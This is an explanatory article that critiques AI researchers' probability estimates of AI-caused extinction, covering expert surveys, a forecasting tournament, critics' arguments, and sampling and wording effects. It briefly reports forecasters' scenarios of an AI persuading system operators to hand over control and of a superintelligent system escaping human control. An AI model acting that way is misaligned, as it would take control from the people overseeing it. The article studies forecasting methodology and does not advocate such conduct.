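# Critiques of AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe risk

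## What the estimates are and where they come from

Journalists, pollsters and colleagues often ask AI researchers how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity. The answer is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The broader term existential risk covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. Estimates of p(doom) span nearly the whole scale. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has given a figure below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one above 95%.

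In September 2026 these figures reached a far larger audience. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that no data backed the number. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People give a high p(doom) as one reason for such drastic policies, and how good a reason it is depends partly on what kind of number it is.

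### Counting and judging

A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of having an accident from what happened to similar drivers. If 5,000 out of 100,000 drivers in the same city had an accident last year, the insurer starts from 5%, and can then narrow the comparison to drivers of the same age or with the same type of car. The 5% is a frequency, and the set of past cases behind it is the reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and leading critics of p(doom), use car insurance as their example of a well-grounded estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They suggest that the insurer's answer might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which is close enough for setting a premium.

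A subjective probability is a number expressing how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it is based on data or a model. Suppose a woman says there is a 70% chance that her brother will marry his girlfriend. She has no data on similar couples and is relying on what she knows about these two people. Her sister could watch the same couple and say 40% without either of them having made a mistake in arithmetic. The number is still meaningful, because someone who really believes the 70% should prefer betting on the wedding to betting on a coin toss.

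Every p(doom) is a subjective probability, because AI has never caused an extinction and there are no past cases to count. That doesn't necessarily make it worthless, since a person can reach a subjective probability by careful reasoning from other facts, but expressing it as a number doesn't make it more reliable. An insurer can support a 5% estimate with records of thousands of accidents, while a researcher who gives a p(doom) of 5% has no comparable records.

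### The survey of AI authors

A statement like the one from Anthropic gives one person's view. For the opinion of the field, people usually turn to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

Most of the figures below come from the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Of these, 2,778 responded, roughly 15% of those with a working address. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the responses were collected.

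For the main question about outcomes, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the averages of the 2,704 answers, as reported in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. The options are slightly reworded.

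| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| Good on the whole | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on the whole | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as the extinction of humanity | 5% | 9% |

The headline number is the 5% in the bottom row. If one article reports 9% and another reports 5%, they are probably citing the mean and the median of the same survey. The two differ because extreme answers affect the mean more. Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 98, divided by seven, or 14%. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 19% and the median would still be 5%.

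Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Someone could correctly cite the survey to report either that researchers' fears had dropped by about a third or that nothing had changed. Each respondent's five probabilities had to add up to 100%. The five means do, but the five medians add up to only 75%, so no single respondent could have submitted them as a forecast.

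Individual estimates varied widely. Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The median answers to three further questions, which were more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, were 5% or 10% depending on the wording. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and others ran an earlier survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which the median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

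Grace and her co-authors present these estimates as one piece of evidence among several, not as a measurement of the risk. They argue that people who know the technology can make better-informed guesses than most. But they also point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

### The tournament

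A survey respondent may spend a minute or two on a question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to see what happens when people spend months on it. Philip Tetlock, one of the institute's leaders, had identified "superforecasters" in earlier research. These are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that have resolved, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The tournament's 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks.

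Tetlock's team asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, in a recruitment notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged the teams, so the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

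The organisers also had to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can check until 2100, if at all, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. Separate prizes went to well-argued explanations. It is an open question whether skill at predicting other people's opinions has much to do with skill at predicting events up to 2100, but the method at least gave participants a reason to take the exercise seriously.

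Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the following medians. "Extinction" here includes the human population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
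| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so their median is imprecise. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval for it of 0.49% to 10%, against 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These intervals measure how far the median might move with a different sample of participants. Each participant's own uncertainty, which the intervals don't measure, could be a good deal greater.

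Months of argument did little to close the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although money was offered for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, also reports that neither side materially moved the other. The format may be partly responsible. In a comment under the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory.

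The survey's 5% and the tournament's 3% and 0.38% are answers to different questions. Grace's respondents had to assume that machines will one day outdo people at everything, and they had no deadline. The tournament's forecasters did not have to assume this, and their forecasts stopped at 2100, so anyone who doubted that such machines would arrive in time had a reason to give a lower estimate. The assumption matters a good deal. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as deeply, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, although the two questions were worded slightly differently. News stories that quote a p(doom) usually leave out both the deadline and the assumption.

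Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

### Three separate charges

Critics of these estimates make three charges, often in one breath, and it helps to pull them apart.

One criticism is that the numbers have no sound basis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither past cases nor any established theory can support a probability of extinction from AI, so even expert or well-trained forecasters can only guess. Another criticism is that the surveys measure opinion badly. The people who respond may think differently from those who do not (nonresponse bias), or the wording may push the answers up or down (a framing effect). A third criticism is that a researcher who says "10%" faces no penalty if the true figure is a thousand times smaller, and need not live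 any differently for having said it. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty, do not bind the speaker and cannot readily be checked.

Any of these criticisms could be true while the others are false. If Grace had received honest answers from all 20,000 authors to a perfectly worded question, she would know exactly what AI researchers believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that she had 20,000 guesses. If somebody found a sound way to calculate the risk tomorrow, a survey with an unrepresentative sample would still misreport what researchers think about it. How much someone gives up because of an estimate is also separate from how well founded it is. One person might quit a well-paid job over a 30% guess, while another mentions in passing a 1% estimate that took a year of careful modelling.

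The charge of cheap talk also fits some sources better than others. It fits a post on X well, because the speaker has an audience, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in AI safety circles a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. It fits the survey less well, because the organisers promised anonymity, and the tournament least, because participants put in months of work and part of their reward depended on their forecasts. The charge about the basis of the estimates applies equally to all of them.

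None of the three criticisms shows on its own that the risk is low. If there is no basis for an estimate of 10%, there is also no basis for a confident estimate of 0.01%. A skewed sample could overrepresent either the worried or the dismissive, and a critic has to check which. People can also be right when they risk nothing by making a claim. To conclude that the danger is small, a critic needs a further argument, for instance that the estimates are mostly too high. Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument of this kind, but they do not conclude that governments should do nothing about existential risk from AI. They want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

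## The argument that no method supports the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor open *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by saying that people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. They think people have stopped asking for evidence when the subject is AI. In their view, a forecaster could persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by calculating the probability from a model they both trust, or by asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement. They conclude that none of these works for extinction from AI.

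### Past cases and models

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, since a political forecaster already has more choice of reference class than a car insurer. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which a forecaster could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would have. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the uncertainty is about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these comparisons helps answer either question.

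A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology, the authors' newsletter, proposed another reference class: meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Using that class would give a very high estimate of the risk in a world where AI is smarter than people and independent of them, while using electricity and the railways would give an estimate close to zero. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, and no data can show which choice is right.

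A good model can make it possible to estimate a probability without past cases. A poker player may need one more heart for a flush, with one card to come. If she knows that nine of the 46 cards she can't see are hearts, she can calculate that her chance is about 20%, even if she has never played before.

Among threats to human survival, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, whose risk can be estimated because a strike is a purely physical event. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts much larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics then help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

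Extrapolation is far less reliable where people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries extrapolating from terrorist attacks. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular relation between how many people an attack kills and how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending that relation to an attack that kills everybody gives a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years, and titotal advises readers not to take the figure very seriously. The relation holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation extends that range by another factor of ten million. If the line on the graph bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

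Forecasters have much less to extrapolate from for AI. Several researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if both were right, they would help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

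Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* recounts how one forecaster did this with 11 claims and got about 37.5%. The forecaster thought this was far too high, corrected for possible biases and ended at 3.38%. The correction lowered the estimate by a factor of 11, more than the gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters. A year later, the forecaster's estimate was 17.42%. A commenter on the newsletter multiplied five steps and got about 1%.

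Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer if the steps aren't independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was probably strong enough to survive the later ones too. Breaking a forecast into steps does have one use, which is to show where people disagree. The commenter who got 1% had put the chance of failing to align powerful AI at 20%, and someone else disputed that step, which they couldn't have done if the commenter had given only the final 1%.

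### Judgement, and what averaging can do for it

Without a method, the estimates rest on personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling a probability subjective gives it no basis and only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They also deny that a strong forecasting record on ordinary questions, which might otherwise make up for the missing explanation, shows skill at judging the risk of extinction.

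Critics cite the wide spread of the estimates as evidence that they are unreliable. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to tell from zero on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at a factor of 100 or more. Comparing the high end of one group's estimates with the low end of the other's makes the gap look larger than a comparison of medians would, since the medians differ by a factor of eight. But the AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

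Narayanan and Kapoor found the forecasters' written reasons even less impressive. Some forecasters imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leaving Earth alone because space has more resources. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's.

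Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasters' estimates are wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging them, the usual remedy for scattered guesses, would not remove the error. If ten people weigh a suitcase on ten cheap scales, some scales will read high and others low, and the average will probably beat most of the single readings. But if they all use one scale that reads three kilos too heavy, the average will also be three kilos too heavy.

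Averaging forecasts reduces error less when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If each of *n* forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, then the error of their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. If the typical error is 20 percentage points and the correlation is 0.5, the average of 100 forecasters will typically be off by 14.2 points, and the average of a million by 14.1.

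Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about p(doom) are, and Narayanan and Kapoor say only that most forecasters "might" share the same biases. titotal describes one way they could come to share a bias. A prominent thinker writes 5% in a report, others start from that figure when asked for their own estimates, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first person had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

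Language models provide an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the extinction questions from Grace's 2023 survey, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

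The models agree with each other much more closely than the researchers do, but developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The 241 answers may therefore be worth little more than one as evidence. They do vary with price, so the models aren't all repeating a single figure. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some information about their own abilities, but adds that his data don't show this.

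The researchers disagree so widely that they are unlikely to all be repeating one number, but most of their estimates must be far from the truth, whatever it is. Agreement among them would be stronger evidence if they had reached it by different reasoning, and checking that requires collecting their reasons along with their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasons, and say that policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers.

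### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the principle of liberal democracy that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans something therefore owes its citizens an explanation, while a tipster at the Kentucky Derby doesn't, because people can ignore the tip. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run. Such a rule would burden the companies and researchers who benefit from these models, and the government would have to tell them why. A forecaster's 10% estimate is not much of a reason if the forecaster can't explain it.

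Much of the argument depends on this political premise, which is why the two don't object to p(doom) as an academic exercise or as an aid to a company's private planning. They also say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to unique events. They complain that these particular estimates are unreliable and unexplained, and they accept that this could change, though they don't expect it to.

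One commenter on AI as Normal Technology accused it of a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim while encouraging readers to believe a bolder one. The modest claim is that 5% isn't a measurement, and the bolder one is that officials may disregard what the experts fear. The commenter asks readers to imagine that many national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons next year at around 5%, an estimate no sensible government would dismiss as unscientific.

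That seems right, but a sensible government wouldn't act on the 5% alone either. It would ask the experts what they had seen, and if they described troop movements and intercepted orders, it would act on those. A survey of AI researchers is likewise a good reason to hear their arguments, though it is a poor substitute for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to ignore such surveys altogether goes further than their argument requires.

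### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Officials often compare policies by expected value, multiplying what is at stake by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. If the calculation also includes everyone who might ever be born, even a minuscule probability outweighs all other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists justifies believing in him, because the reward would be infinite. They add that even if only people alive today are counted, a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development, although nobody can say whether the figure should be 1% or 0.01%.

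In a recent example, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is correct, and he presents the reduction as hypothetical and admits that he is far too uncertain to argue for a position. But if the reduction were 0.0001%, the same calculation would give about eight thousand lives, and no measurement could distinguish the two cases.

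It is also hard to estimate how far safety work would reduce the risk. Another commenter points out that the risk from asteroids has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human effort, and part of that effort already goes into making it controllable. When a researcher gives a p(doom) of 5%, it is often unclear how much safety work the figure assumes, so it is also unclear what additional safety work would achieve.

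Worrying about unlikely disasters can still be reasonable. An engineer who finds a 1-in-10,000 chance that a critical part of a nuclear power station will fail should replace the part. But she bases her estimate on test data and knows what the replacement will do. The comparison with Pascal also doesn't fit everyone who fears AI. Yudkowsky, for instance, thinks catastrophe is very likely, so his case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss.

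### Not acting is also a bet

The most common objection in the comments on the essay was that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody can estimate the risk, but they also wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a judgement about probability.

Grace makes this point more generally in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that every policy on a new technology is implicitly a bet on its benefits and harms, so governments have to guess. When good models are missing, she would often rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is in charge. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and she thinks the survey corrected that false belief. But she says that urgent, more dedicated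 analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers, which puts her closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than either side's tone suggests.

People who work on forecasting platforms, who have a professional interest in the question, add that numbers are clearer than words, since "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also let outsiders watch opinion change. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Those forecasters, however, were reacting to fresh news about a border, and they soon learned whether they were right.

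Clear numbers can still leave people confused about how worried to be. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for people whose p(doom) is about a thousand times lower.

A government that has to rely on expert judgement can ask for it in forms other than a single percentage. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available, but recommends other ways to express uncertainty. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% might do better to report the whole range than to pick 1%.

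Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness in a footnote. They say that people use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom, and so have to justify those estimates and address the suspicion that they are inflated. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

That is a reasonable rule about who has to explain themselves, but it is less helpful about what to do until they have. A company usually has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even though some patients suffer while they wait. People who think of advanced AI as an untested medicine will put the burden of proof on the developers, while those who think of it as a new kind of software will put it on the regulator. The footnote assumes the second view without arguing for it. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty,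 makes the neglected point that delay "carries its own risks".

The two critics later acknowledged, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the consequences of inaction are also hugely uncertain. They recommended policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if the policies' assumptions turned out to be wrong, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic rejects their view of AI but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct.

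But they also cautiously recommended policies such as promoting competition through open models, and admitted that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. By their own test, that is a bet that superintelligence won't arrive soon. The bet relies on their assumption that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to follow the same patterns unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They don't contradict themselves, because they draw no probability from this comparison, but reasonable people can reject the comparison.

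These critics still accept forecasts about AI that events can test within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the AI 2027 team, known for its scenario of rapid takeover, predicts that existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028 and that AI will remain unsuitable for work requiring very high reliability through at least 2029.

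In May 2026 the two wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that precaution is sometimes warranted, but needs a stronger justification the more it restricts people who have done no harm and the more it bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and requiring a licence for every powerful model as extreme. They prefer resilience, such as securing hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. These measures defend against human misuse. It is much less obvious what would defend against a superintelligent system that has escaped human control, so the case for waiting is weakest for the outcome that worries many people with a high p(doom).

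By their test, the boldest current proposals need the strongest reasons. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Critics can examine that claim without agreeing on any p(doom).

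Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 piece among their foundational essays, in a collection with entries up to August 2026. In a July 2026 talk, published in the newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that keep building better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". One reason he gave was that even a superintelligent AI would have to wait years for the results of clinical trials. But his listeners couldn't tell whether he meant a chance of one in twenty or one in ten thousand, and some of them would worry about the first but not the second.

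## Who answers the surveys and how wording changes the answers

A survey can accurately report AI researchers' p(doom) estimates even if every estimate is a guess. Critics doubt that the 2023 AI Impacts survey did so, because of who answered it and how the organisers worded the questions.

### The 85% who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team reached took part. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of these participants gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The true share among everyone reached could be anywhere from about 9% (58% of 15%), if all the non-respondents would have answered below 5%, to about 94%, if all of them would have answered 5% or more. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the non-respondents.

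The bias from non-response depends on how far the non-respondents differ from the respondents. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum summary of the results, a reader posting as lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI had less reason to open the survey, and that leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60%. Grace and colleagues reply in their paper that their 15% response rate is normal for a survey like theirs. An analysis of 199 surveys put the median rate at 26%, and suggested about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. That is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a normal response rate can still leave the results biased. lilly also suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 instead of $50. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response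 rate.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to estimate the size of the bias. If people who fear AI were three times as likely to respond as others, then the roughly 40% of respondents who gave disaster at least a 10% chance would represent about 20% of the field. He thought a threefold difference implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about AI progress. Among the groups the team could compare, such as academics and industry researchers, response rates differed by a factor of at most about 1.5. A bias of that size would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

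The same reasoning gives less support to the claim that *most* AI researchers see a chance of at least 5%. Suppose a share *s* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't. The share in the whole field is then *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 58%, this falls to half when *k* is about 1.4, so a fairly modest bias would turn the majority into a minority and pull the median below 5%. If *k* is 3, which Christiano finds implausible, nearly a third of the field (32%) would still put the chance at 5% or more. The bias could also run the other way, in which case the survey understates how worried the field is.

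Grace and her co-authors checked for some kinds of response bias by looking up public details for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees gave higher estimates of extinction than the rest, so a full response from Asia might have raised the result a little. These checks can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same job, region and career.

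### Objections from people on the invitation list

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes three researchers who were invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines will outdo humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions give no mechanism for human extinction and are vague about what the imagined AI could do and when. He thinks such talk distracts from harms that are already happening. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she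 generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that nonresponse like hers leaves more junior people in the sample, and she objects that the survey team left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Mitchell's guess about seniority is partly right. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author. But 59% of those who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost exactly the same share as among all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%, so long experience may go with a little less worry. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five possible outcomes. Three other questions on extinction don't include that assumption, and the answers were no lower.

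Dietterich, a sceptic who saw the questions and declined, is an example of the bias at issue. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that there can't be many like him. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered anything finished the survey. If questions about extinction put people off, more should have left when they reached those questions. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question.

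That calculation leaves out the 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, who left without answering anything. Grace thinks any bias this could have caused is small, since extinction first comes up on the third page and many had probably left by then. She is probably right, but if all 492 had stayed and answered below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would have dropped from a 58% majority to 49%. In 2024 Grace added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them declined partly because they feared the effects of such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down.

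Her best evidence is that respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median answer of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group. Someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents whether people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which would be surprising in a sample full of activists.

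People who had discussed the subject at most a few times gave the same median, 5%, as the whole sample. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%, but it is also good evidence that the number is uninformed, since it is hard to see what expertise contributed to it. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and they took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. Christiano, replying to lilly under Grace's post, called this lack of thought a much larger complication than nonresponse.

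Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median for extinction, 9%. Grace and colleagues leave open whether reflection makes researchers more worried or worried researchers reflect more. The size of the difference is also unclear, because two tables in their appendix conflict. In one, 71% of the people who had thought most gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put the group's median above 10%. In the other, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5% on the same question.

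Grace and colleagues report no measure of respondents' confidence in their estimates, so a researcher who would drop from 5% to 0.5% after an hour's reading counts the same as one who has defended 5% for years. A question about confidence would have been easy to add. When Kauk put one of the survey's extinction questions to language models, he asked each for a 90% interval as well as a single figure.

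### Four ways to ask about disaster

Every respondent who finished the survey estimated the chance of something like extinction twice, once in the question with five outcomes and once in one of three versions of a direct question. The first version asked about "future AI advances" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second added "within the next 100 years", and the third replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

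| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the broader question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the team assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

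The doubling of the median overstates how much the answers differed. Most people answer in round numbers, and the share giving 10% or more was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. That four-point difference could easily be chance, but because the two shares fall on either side of half, the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. It is still odd that the narrower question didn't draw lower answers. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

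The means differ more than the medians. The mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and about 16% for extinction from AI advances, although only the first question assumed very powerful machines. The question format may be one reason. In the first question, respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, so they had to take points from the good outcomes to give them to the worst. The second asked only about extinction, so respondents could write any number without thinking about the alternatives.

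Grace takes the broadly similar answers as a sign that the result is robust. It is robust in that no version produced a median near zero. But some of these changes should have changed the answers, and adding a 100-year deadline didn't move the median. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within the century, or they may have been expressing a general unease that didn't depend on the details of the question.

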